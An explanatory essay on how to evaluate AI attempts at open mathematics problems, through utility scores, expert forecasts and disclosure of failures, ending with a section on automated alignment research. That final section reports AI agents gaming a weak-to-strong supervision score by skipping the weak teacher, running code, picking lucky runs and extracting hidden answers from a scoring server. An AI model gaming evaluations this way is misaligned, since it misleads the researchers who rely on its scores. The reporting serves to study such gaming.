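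Lakatos's earlier *Proofs and Refutations* follows an imaginary class discussing Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, corners − edges + faces = 2. When someone produces an exception, such as a solid with a hole through it, one response is to redefine "polyhedron" to exclude it. The danger is that this saves the formula without teaching anyone anything. A better response is to find the step in the proof that fails for the exception and make it a condition of the theorem.

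Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules, a proof of either answer can win the prize for P versus NP or Navier–Stokes. For the other Millennium problems, a counterexample wins only if the institute's advisers think it effectively resolves the question. If the problem survives with rewording or the exclusion of a special case, they may recommend a small prize from other funds. The rules offer nothing for a reformulation when it appears, but if a later solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, the advisers may recommend including their author in the award. Crediting a reduction only after someone has used it is sensible for a prize, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has to judge the reduction sooner.

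In a 1994 essay, William Thurston measured success in mathematics by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly" about the subject, a standard Tao quotes approvingly. By this standard, a reformulation can be valuable even if it never leads to a proof, and Holtz's reduction could be worth more than another 17 million lines of Lean. Tao considers the most valuable part of research to be a late stage in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality and find "its right proof rather than its first proof".

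It would be a mistake to score a reformulation by how much it helps readers understand, because understanding differs from reader to reader and a smooth explanation can make people feel that they understand when they don't. Tao warns that the goals of mathematics used to advance together, so that solving problems was a usable proxy for the rest, and that AI systems are unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it stands for. A system rewarded whenever readers reported understanding would probably learn to write reassuring text. A somewhat better check is to ask readers to use the new form, for example to derive a case that the author left out.

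Abouzaid and colleagues consider it at least as important to find interesting conjectures and the right definitions and frameworks as to prove things, though they admit they have no way to test AI systems on this. Problem 7 shows what a test of proofs alone leaves out. Its contributor, Sucharit Sarkar, wrote that the novelty was in defining a certain geometric object, whose properties are fairly easy to work out once one understands the definition. Sarkar and two coauthors needed only a few hours to find that the object isn't always contractible, meaning it can't always be shrunk to a point. All four AI systems also got this right, but the problem had given them the definition.

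## Judging an attempt by what it helps solve next

Asking readers to derive a new case from a reformulation is one version of a more general test, in which an attempt has merit if it makes related problems easier to solve. A reviewer can apply this test without knowing how to solve the original problem, as long as someone can check the answers to the related ones.

Let s(q) be a solver's success rate on a related question q, and s(q | C) its success rate when it can also read the attempt C. The merit of C is the average gain over m related questions:

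V(C) = (1/m) × Σ [s(qᵢ | C) − s(qᵢ)]

If the result is negative, the attempt misleads the solver.

### An example with four questions

Suppose the original problem is to count the strings of 20 zeros and ones in which no two ones are next to each other. The answer is 17,711. In attempt A, the solver points out that every such string ends in either 0 or 01, so the count for length n is the sum of the counts for lengths n − 1 and n − 2. The solver then stops adding one step too early and answers 10,946. In attempt B, the solver has a computer list all 1,048,576 strings and correctly reports that 17,711 qualify.

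A solver without a computer then tries four related questions, with these invented success rates:

| Related question | No attempt | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same count for length 30 | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| Ways to cover a 2 × 30 strip with dominoes | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| The same count for length 4 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Ways to fill an 8 × 8 grid with no neighbouring ones | 0% | 0% | 0% |
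| Average | 30% | 55% | 27.5% |

Attempt A scores +25 percentage points. Attempt B scores −2.5 because it leads the solver to start listing a billion strings. The last two questions contribute nothing, since one is too easy and the other too hard, and dropping them would double A's score to 50.

### Consequence-based utility

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, tested a version of this measure that they call consequence-based utility. Their score is the average success rate with the attempt provided, without subtracting the baseline, so A would get 55 and B 27.5. Omitting the subtraction doesn't change the ranking of attempts at the same problem, because they share one baseline. But the score can't show whether an attempt helps at all, and it can't fairly compare attempts at different problems.

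The team collected 70 research-level questions from mathematics faculty, with up to two related questions for each, 122 in total. The question writers received about $600 per set and had to write related questions that become straightforward once someone understands the original, for example because the same key lemma solves both. One original question asks for a number attached to the symmetry group D<sub>8</sub>, and a related one asks for the same number for E<sub>7</sub>.

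Each original question came with an expert's solution and nine AI solutions that people had checked by hand, four correct and five wrong. Four models then tried the related questions with one of these solutions in the prompt. For comparison, the same models graded each solution directly on a scale from 1 to 10. Both methods used 64 runs and similar amounts of computing.

| Model | Top-ranked solution is correct: direct grade | Top-ranked solution is correct: utility | Correct beats wrong: direct grade | Correct beats wrong: utility |
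|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |

The last two columns show how often a correct solution outscored a wrong one, with ties counting half, so random scores would give 50 percent. The team also tried four reward models, which are trained to predict the quality of an answer. The best reached 67.9 percent on this measure and the worst 20.8 percent.

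Utility didn't always do better than direct grading. With Qwen3-235B, direct grading put 80.0 percent of the correct solutions in its top five, compared with 74.2 percent for utility. Utility's largest gains were on the experts' own solutions, which were often terse. With GPT-OSS-120B, the expert's solution scored higher than the average wrong one 48.6 percent of the time under direct grading and 82.9 percent of the time under utility.

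The most relevant result for open problems is that as the questions became harder for the model, its direct grades separated correct solutions from wrong ones much less well, while the utility scores held up.

Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that had below-average utility even though GPT-OSS-120B had graded them above average. Of these, 80 skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, and 35 relied on outside results without deriving them or stating their conditions. First Proof's referees complained about similar faults. It makes sense that solutions with these faults have low utility, because a solver can't reuse a missing step. However, the team chose these 112 cases because their utility scores were correctly low, so they don't show how often the scores are wrong.

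### Where the measure breaks down

One objection is that a wrong proof may contain a helpful idea, as attempt A does. In the experiment this rarely misled the solvers, and only 8 to 14 percent of wrong solutions scored above the average for their problem. That answers the objection if the aim is to find correct solutions, but a reviewer looking for partial progress would want helpful wrong solutions to score well. For example, one wrong solution to the D<sub>8</sub> question correctly reduces it to counting certain objects, then counts something else and gets 170 instead of 11,504. Someone working on the E<sub>7</sub> question needs exactly that reduction.

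The opposite problem is more serious, and the paper doesn't solve it. A correct attempt may help with nothing nearby. Euler conjectured that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power, and a computer search in 1966 found that

27<sup>5</sup> + 84<sup>5</sup> + 110<sup>5</sup> + 133<sup>5</sup> = 144<sup>5</sup>.

This settles the question for fifth powers, but someone who sees only the numbers learns very little about sixth powers. In the experiment, only 52 percent of the correct AI solutions had above-average utility with Qwen3-235B, while 90 percent got above-average direct grades. A low utility score is therefore a weak reason to discard an attempt.

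The choice of related questions can also decide the result. If the four questions in the example had all resembled "How many strings of length 20 do contain two neighbouring ones?", B would have won easily, because the solver could subtract 17,711 from 1,048,576. Kaliszyk and Urban (2013) met this problem in *Lemma Mining over HOL Light*, when they measured how much extra lemmas helped automated provers with about 1,950 theorems from a formal library. The provers' success rate rose from 65.2 to 76.5 percent, but some of the lemmas came from the original proof of the theorem being tested and could be almost as hard to prove as the theorem itself. Without those lemmas, the rate reached only 66.3 percent. In their strictest test, on a tenth of the theorems, it rose from 61.7 to 64.8 percent.

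Son and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that experts don't have to write the related questions. They took some from earlier papers and had Gemini 3 Pro write others. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, the top-ranked solution was correct 79 and 72 percent of the time on these two sets, compared with 43 and 45 percent for direct grading. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because AI models supplied the reference answers and decided which solutions counted as correct. The original questions still came from proved theorems. Nobody yet understands an open problem well enough to write questions that become easy once it is understood.

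Even an excellent attempt may also add nothing because the solver can already use the trick without seeing it. On a set of easier contest problems, direct grading picked a correct solution 93.5 percent of the time, compared with only 85.6 percent for utility. The paper recommends choosing related questions that the solver gets right only some of the time.

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, take a different approach to the same problem by choosing lemmas that are hard to rediscover. Their system starts from three axioms of logic and one inference rule, and keeps general theorems that it has proved before but can't reliably prove again. It estimates its chance of proving a theorem as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of successes in n tries, so a theorem with no successes in eight tries gets 10 percent. Language models proved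 more when their prompts included these theorems.

If a harness used utility as a reward, it could probably raise its scores by adding a short textbook on the subject to every attempt. The solver would do better on the related questions even though the attempt contained nothing new. One defence would be to give the solver a good textbook chapter when measuring the baseline, instead of no added material. Son and colleagues did not test partial proofs or attempts designed to exploit the score, and they leave the study of open problems to future work.

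### Follow-up work as evidence

Mathematicians have long used a slower version of this test, in which they wait to see what others do with a result. In 2026 the wait was sometimes short. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Erdős thought that square grids were essentially the best arrangement, but the model used algebraic number theory to find much better ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

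A week after the announcement, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) settled another old question. The conjecture was that for any n different numbers, either the pairwise sums or the pairwise products must take close to n² different values. For example, the numbers 1 to n have few different sums but many products, while powers of two have the reverse. The paper constructs sets of real numbers for which both counts are smaller than n² by a factor that grows as a fixed power of n. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers. Bloom and colleagues write that the AI result inspired them to look again at number fields as a source of counterexamples, though almost all of their proof is human work.

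By August 1, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five papers that built on the unit distance result, including this one. OpenAI benefits from publishing such a list, but the papers are real and cover several fields.

Follow-up papers show what people did with a result, but not what they would have done without it. Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, provides a rare estimate of the latter. Huang told GPT-5.5 Pro that the conjecture was false and asked for a proof, without showing it the unit distance result. The model predates both disproofs and had no web access, yet it succeeded in 7 of 8 runs. By the formula, the unit distance proof could have added at most 12.5 percentage points for this solver. It may have been worth far more to the human authors, who, unlike the prompted model, didn't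 know that a disproof existed.

A count of follow-ups can also mislead for other reasons:

- **A follow-up can lose its value.** Saha, Xu and Ye (2026), in *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH*, one of the five papers on OpenAI's list, used the unit distance techniques to show that a geometry problem is hard if a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. October's 3-SAT algorithm refuted that hypothesis too, and the paper's evidence of hardness went with it.
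- **AI has made follow-ups cheap.** Ben Green of Oxford obtained an elegant version of the Landau–Siegel proof through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model, and Quanta Magazine quotes Green's disclaimer that "no human originality is claimed". Three others then used AI to simplify Green's version further. A simpler proof is still useful, but its existence no longer shows that someone thought the result was worth months of work.
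- **Later work can hide an attempt's contribution.** Scientific American describes two mathematicians who used a ChatGPT proof as a step in their work, then replaced it with a colleague's more general one. They later found similar ideas in older publications, so it is unclear how much credit the AI proof should get.
- **Bad writing delays it.** In August, Alpöge used Claude to show that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which settled a question from 1947. A computer soon checked a version of the statement, but Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the effort to digest the argument had "just begun".

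Reuse may also be a poor guide to what mathematicians value. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tried to predict which theorems in Lean's library people had singled out by listing them as main results, putting them on lists of important theorems or naming them. Ranking theorems by how much later proofs used them put a singled-out theorem above an ordinary one in only 58 to 63 percent of pairs. Ranking them by features available once a theorem was proved, such as the lengths of its statement and proof, did so in 78 to 83 percent, and adding later use barely changed this. But a dull lemma can be exactly what the next proof needs, so this is stronger evidence against reuse as a measure of interest than against reuse as a measure of progress.

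Even when follow-up work is good evidence, it comes too late to help a reviewer decide what to read. The unit distance result led to a major paper within a week, but it had arrived with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians explained and endorsed it. A reviewer with 200 unread AI attempts has to choose which to read before anyone can build on them. Follow-ups would be more useful for testing faster measures, for instance by checking a year later whether attempts with high utility had led to more new results.

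### Forecasts before and after reading

Experts could also predict the effect of an attempt instead of waiting for it. Each expert estimates the chance that someone will settle the problem by a fixed date, reads the attempt, and estimates it again. If the average rises from 4 to 10 percent, the attempt scores +6 points. Unlike utility, this method needs no related questions, and it lets experts use anything they know about the field.

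The forecast should cover whether the problem will be either proved or disproved, since a good attempt may make a disproof more likely. A barrier result could lower this forecast by ruling out the most popular approach, but it would still be valuable.

The starting figure is hard to get right. Under a simple rule due to Laplace, a problem that has been open for n years has a 1/(n + 2) chance of being solved in the next year. *Measure is unceasing* (2023) describes a project to test this rule on a list of conjectures. For the unit distance conjecture, open for about 80 years, the rule would have given a 1.2 percent chance just before the disproof. The rule doesn't account for AI, but forecasters who know about AI have also been far off. On a question by isinlor (2020) on the forecasting site Metaculus, 61 forecasters expected the next Millennium Prize problem to be solved in September 2031,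 with a likely range starting in October 2028. That forecast dates from November 2025 or later, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026.

The outcome of one problem can't show whether the 4 or the 10 percent was the better forecast. If experts gave each of the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* a 4 percent chance, they would expect about three solutions, and at 10 percent they would expect about seven, so even the whole set would only roughly distinguish the two forecasts. Such a test could now finish quickly, though, since 17 of the 68 were solved within months.

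Experts may also become more optimistic because an attempt is well written. Organisers could measure this by giving some of them a polished proof that referees have already rejected. If their forecasts rise as much as those of the experts who read the real attempt, the score reflects persuasion. Forecasts take at least as much expert time as ordinary refereeing, because every expert has to read the attempt carefully, so they make sense only for the few attempts that have already passed a quicker test.

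## Keeping count of AI attempts on open problems

Any quick test for promising attempts will pass some bad ones, and these can outnumber the good ones it passes, as they did in Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems. A reviewer deciding how far to trust a pass needs to know roughly how many attempts were tested and what share of them were good.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 1 attempt in 100 is sound, and a review passes 90 percent of the sound attempts and 5 percent of the unsound ones. Out of 10,000 attempts:

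1. 100 are sound, and 90 of these pass.
2. 9,900 are unsound, and 495 of these pass.
3. The 585 passes include only 90 sound attempts, or about 15 percent.

The review gives the right verdict on 95 percent of all the attempts, but 85 percent of the ones it passes are unsound.

The effect of a second review is easy to calculate using odds. The odds that an attempt is sound start at 1 to 99. A sound attempt is 18 times as likely to pass review as an unsound one (90/5), so one pass raises the odds to 18 to 99. If the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, a second pass multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 99, which is a 77 percent chance that the attempt is sound. However, the second review also rejects 9 more of the sound attempts.

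This works much less well if the reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose 2.5 percent of unsound attempts have a flaw that no reviewer of this kind ever notices. Each reviewer still passes 5 percent of unsound attempts overall, and the rest of their errors are independent:

| Reviews passed | Sound attempts left | Unsound left (independent errors) | Share sound | Unsound left (shared blind spot) | Share sound |
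|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 495 | 15% |
| 2 | 81 | 25 | 77% | 254 | 24% |
| 3 | 73 | 1 | 98% | 248 | 23% |

With the blind spot, a third review makes things slightly worse. It rejects another 8 sound attempts but only 6 unsound ones, because nearly all the remaining unsound attempts are ones these reviewers can't catch. Running the same AI grader again is the easiest way to create a shared blind spot, but two human referees who trust the same misquoted theorem also have one.

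The share of attempts that are sound before review matters as much as the quality of the review. If 1 attempt in 10 were sound instead of 1 in 100, 67 percent of those that passed a single review would be sound. Nobody can estimate the starting share without a record of the failed attempts.

### The failures behind a success

A system that solves 1 percent of the problems it tries will solve about 40 out of 4,000. A reader who sees only those 40 solutions can't tell that system from one that tried 50 problems and solved 40.

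OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026 but did not say how many problems it had tried. The company called the results a selection and put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success, but the quoted remark doesn't include a number.

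*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, shows how much such an announcement can leave out. It describes an official test, in which GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 Erdős conjectures, and a less systematic series of attempts with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra settled five conjectures at least once. It succeeded every time on two of them, in two of four attempts on problem 1 (the one about subset sums), and in one of three attempts on each of the other two. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems settled none of them.

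The whole exercise cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures settled. The cheapest successful attempts, one for each conjecture, cost less than $1,600 in total. Someone who published only those five transcripts could truthfully report the smaller figure, and readers would underestimate the cost of such results by a factor of almost 140.

Failures are informative only if the failed problems resemble the solved ones. AGMAI, an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study, drew on more than 600 survey replies for its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It says an AI company that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and disclose how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve. The group also asks for the model's name, the prompts, a summary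 of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.

### Public records and their categories

The best-known public record is a wiki, begun by Terence Tao, that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems and separates full solutions, partial results and attempts that made no progress. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports two of Tao's caveats. First, the Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty, and mathematicians have never seriously worked on many of the easy ones, so a problem may have stayed open for 50 years without a serious attempt. Second, an AI solution may already be in print, as Aletheia's team found. Scientific American, citing a page Tao had started, reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems from open to solved since October 2025, mostly through better literature searches.

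The wiki is useful for finding out what has happened to a given problem, but it can't supply a success rate. People have little reason to report an attempt that went nowhere, so the "no progress" entries are probably the least complete.

Google DeepMind sorts results on two scales, which it proposed in its main paper on Aletheia, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026). The autonomy scale has three levels: mainly human work, collaboration, and essentially autonomous AI work. The significance scale runs from negligible novelty, through minor novelty and publishable research, to a major advance and a landmark breakthrough.

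Autonomy and significance need separate scales because a more autonomous result isn't necessarily more significant. Aletheia solved Erdős problem 1051 by itself, and Feng and colleagues considered the result only slightly non-trivial. People and AI collaborated on the research paper that generalised it. However, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a paper in which Aletheia produced all the mathematical content, a calculation of constants called eigenweights.

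Feng and colleagues used four categories for the Erdős run: two new full solutions; three partial solutions; three rediscoveries, where Aletheia worked out an answer that people later found in print; and five cases where it found the published solution. The run therefore produced 2, 5, 8 or 13 successes, depending on which categories one counts. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* credits it with four autonomous solutions, which matches none of these totals. The team also published its failures, on Tao's advice.

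Epoch AI fixes its list of problems in advance, so that every failure counts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes this as supplying a "denominator" for AI results. Its first set, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, contains problems from working mathematicians, and an editorial board of three mathematicians assigns each to one of four tiers:

| Tier | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
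| Moderately interesting | The problem is at least 10 years old, and two independent teams or more have worked on it |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if this were their typical output |
| Major advance | Most people in a broad field, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | Most mathematicians would want to know about it, whatever their own area |

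The editors assign the tier before anyone solves the problem, and choose the lower tier when in doubt. Assigning it early is better than grading significance afterwards, when a problem can look easy because someone has solved it, or important because a company has announced the solution.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a program must be able to check each answer. This biases the set toward problems that ask for a specific object or algorithm, which make up most of it. A system can score by finding a counterexample, but the checker can't accept a proof that none exists. Epoch AI guesses that 10 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution the checker could accept. It runs each model four times on each problem and removes a problem from the set once someone solves it. Since September 2026 it has also had a "human + AI" label for cases where people directed the work but probably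 wouldn't have succeeded without AI.

Thomas Bloom picked the second set, 68 Erdős conjectures that made up about a tenth of the Erdős problems then unsolved. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, a solution to any of them had to be one that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Astra solved 3 percent of the list with one $300 attempt at each problem and 7 percent with repeated attempts. By late October, 25 percent had been solved by anyone using any method. All three success rates are correct, so anyone quoting one should say which it is.

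Even in this set, a partial result can count as a complete one. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points of the same colour are exactly 1 apart. The answer was known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the set includes a separate conjecture for each. One of OpenAI's October papers claims that five colours are not enough. If that is right, it settles one of the three conjectures but leaves the original problem open.

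### The 372 results of October 6

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 is the largest test so far of this kind of record-keeping. The company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes almost all of the results to a single AI agent working from a single prompt. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro on average.

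Leech and colleagues compiled figures for the collection as of October 10. Converting their percentages into approximate numbers of problems gives a clearer picture:

| | Problems | Share of those posed |
|---|---|---|
| Posed to the model | 4,000 | 100% |
| With a released result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Claimed as solved in full | 234 | 5.9% |
| Claimed as solved in special cases | 100 | 2.5% |
| With a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

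Saying that the model "solved 372 open problems" would therefore be a considerable exaggeration, although 234 full solutions would still be extraordinary. Leech and colleagues point out that the success rate is also well below the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rate depends heavily on which problems are on the list, so a lower one doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse.

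The Lean proofs are the most secure part of the collection, though Buzzard's figures suggest that about one Lean file in eight doesn't state its paper's main theorem. Errors soon appeared in the rest, and by October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14 others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript. The other two relied on that manuscript's construction.

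The three withdrawals from 722 manuscripts include only mistakes found within four days, so they may understate the error rate. They also had a shared cause, which is a reason not to treat the manuscripts as independent. For instance, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three results had a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole argument would have about an 86 percent chance of holding.

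Mathematicians began sorting the collection almost immediately. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) groups 188 of the papers into 103 families and marks the ones with Lean proofs. Of these families, 40 are in theoretical computer science, 37 in combinatorics and 26 in logic, probability and other areas. Grouping by family is sensible because several papers may belong to one result, and counting papers would give OpenAI extra credit for splitting it.

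Leech and colleagues went further with the most prominent results, scoring each one separately for significance, formal checking, originality, follow-up work and practical use. The 7/8 strip for the zeta function, for example, gets top marks for significance and very low ones for originality and practical use. Readers can use the originality scores to help judge whether the model can invent new methods, and the formal checking scores to help judge which theorems are now safe to cite.

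Specialists could judge importance faster than correctness. In Proofs and Prompts' collection of early reactions, Xiaolei Wu recognised almost all the major open problems in group theory on the list. Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions of two very different problems. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, expected checking and digesting all the proofs to take months of work, and thought the write-ups varied wildly in quality.

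Wilton also complained that OpenAI hadn't shared its failure rates or explained how it selects problems. OpenAI's announcement does mention statistics on the number of problems attempted, and the figure of about 4,000 gives an overall failure rate of roughly 91 percent. But that rate mixes famous problems with obscure ones, so it isn't the count of comparable failures that AGMAI had asked for a week earlier. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

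Lists that other people drew up help to fill this gap, because OpenAI could choose what to attempt and publish but not what was on the lists. Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs cover 90 problems from an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Many of the solutions on Epoch AI's list of 68 conjectures also come from the release. Bloom had chosen those conjectures in August without knowing which would be solved.

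### Limits or filters

Institutions that depend on volunteers have started to ration reviewing. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post papers before publication, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), it called the cap a stopgap and reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). This isn't very surprising, since few people post more than two papers a month and the cap doesn't limit the number of new submitters. Submissions might have risen more without it.

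STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted a wider set of rules for 2027. Each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) explains that STOC adopted the rules because AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. By November the public list had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for the previous two editions.

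A limit on submissions always saves reading time, but it makes a pass more trustworthy only if authors hold back their worst work. Suppose a cap removes 9,000 of the 10,000 attempts at random. The remaining 1,000 include 10 sound ones, and a review passes 9 of these along with about 50 unsound ones, so about 15 percent of the passes are sound, the same share as without the cap. If authors instead held back 9,000 unsound attempts, all 100 sound ones would remain, and 67 percent of the passes would be sound.

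Authors can do this only if they know which of their attempts are good. Someone who submits AI proofs without understanding them doesn't know, and asking the AI may not help much, because AI systems readily approve their own work. Unlike a cap alone, STOC's video addresses this problem directly, because an author who can't follow the proof will find it hard to explain.

Caps on how many papers a mathematician can post may be particularly bad for partial results. Someone limited to two papers a month will probably post complete theorems and leave special cases, or failed approaches with one good lemma, unposted. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, recommends giving credit for meaningful partial progress, even when AI-generated work overlaps with it. It also calls for connected, curated repositories, including places for AI-generated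 results.

The alternative is to let people submit what they like and improve the filters. Lean is the strongest filter available, but it also removes good work. Suppose 30 of the 100 sound attempts come with a Lean proof, and 5 unsound ones get through because their formal statement isn't the intended one. Then 30 of the 35 attempts that pass are sound, or 86 percent, but reviewers never see the other 70 sound attempts. Formalizing a proof can also be a huge task. Epoch AI notes that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

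On balance, it seems better to ration reviewers' time than submissions. A repository can easily hold any number of attempts, as long as each is labeled with what it claims and how far anyone has checked it, and nobody is obliged to read them all. A cap on submissions is still reasonable where human moderators have to look at every paper, as at arXiv, until something better exists. Good attempts can go unread in an open repository, so it needs some way to bring promising ones to an expert's attention.

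AGMAI advises giving more of the work to whoever produces the attempts. Before releasing results that nobody yet understands, a company should search the literature for related ideas, have a model rewrite each proof in conventional style, and formalize it as far as possible. The company should then deposit the papers in a repository that no AI company controls and help pay for understanding them. OpenAI drew on this advice and has promised to fund workshops and conferences, but it put the October results in its own repository, where arXiv's cap of two papers a month didn't apply.

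## Alignment research that can be scored by a number

AI agents now also produce attempts at alignment research faster than people can read them. Unlike most open problems in mathematics, some alignment questions can be turned into an experiment that ends in a score. An agent can then try hundreds of methods and keep the ones that raise the score, without waiting for a referee. This resembles parameterization in mathematics, and in both cases a reviewer has to ask whether reaching the end of the scale would solve the problem.

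### Performance gap recovered

A central question in alignment is how people could supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. It is hard to test a method for this directly, because the supervisors would have no reliable way to mark the results. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a substitute experiment, in which a small language model plays the human supervisor and a larger one plays the more capable system. It needs three test scores:

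1. **Weak:** train the small model on correct answers and test it.
2. **Achieved:** have the small model label new examples, train the large model on those labels, mistakes included, and test the large model.
3. **Ceiling:** train the large model on correct answers and test it.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

PGR = (achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the task is to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The small model is right 60 percent of the time, and the large model trained on its labels is right 75 percent of the time. The ceiling, which is the large model's accuracy when trained on correct answers, is 80 percent. The PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 would mean that the large model did no better than the small model, and a PGR of 1 would mean that it reached the ceiling.

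The last quarter of the gap may be much harder to close than the rest, so a PGR of 0.75 doesn't mean that three quarters of the work is done. The fraction also doesn't show how large the gap is. If the weak score were 78 percent and the ceiling 80, an achieved score of 79.5 would also give a PGR of 0.75, and a chance error of half a point would change the PGR by 0.25. Even at a PGR of 1, the large model in the example would be wrong a fifth of the time.

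Burns and colleagues warned that their experiment might be artificially easy. Large models learn from text written by people, which already contains examples of human-level performance, so the teacher only has to draw out what the model has learned. A system with abilities beyond any human's would have no such examples to learn from.

### From 0.23 to 0.97

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to raise this number. The small model had 0.5 billion parameters and the large one 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which chatbot reply people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23.

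Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. They shared findings and code, and sent their predictions to a separate server, which held the correct answers and returned a PGR. They reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, after 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 in computing costs.

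Wen and colleagues found most of the methods simple and intuitive. One, which scored 0.68, trains the large model first on the half of the examples that the teacher labeled most confidently, then on all of them in smaller steps. A few methods seemed alien to the team, including one that scored 0.75. It checks whether the teacher's label for each training example agrees with the labels on examples that the large model represents similarly. It combines this check with three related measures to select the better half of the examples, and trains only on those. The team could still understand all the methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

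The comparison with the human result is uneven, because the two researchers were tuning existing methods and had less time in total. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Results on new tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports these for the two best methods, with changes allowed only to their settings. The best one reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code, because it relied on the large model's untrained guesses, which were poor there.

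The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, not the one that reached 0.97. They suspect that the simple way they asked Sonnet for its preferences was at fault.

The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with weak supervision. On maths, the most common answer to a question was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and always chose it. On code, agents ran the programs to check whether they worked. Others picked the luckiest of many training runs, or used the server's feedback to work out some of the hidden answers. The team disqualified the entries it caught, but had not predicted any of these methods. Limiting submissions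 stopped such tricks only when the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours.

These attempts fail the reviewer's second question, whether the work is about the stated problem. The experiment is meant to represent supervisors who can't check the answer, so running a program to see if it works doesn't fit, though it is otherwise a sensible test. The usual safeguard, testing on data from a different source, didn't always help. On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder or newer held-out questions. The team used the chat task for the main result because it was harder to game.

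### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the approach to ten faults that public benchmarks already measure. They include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and following disguised harmful requests.

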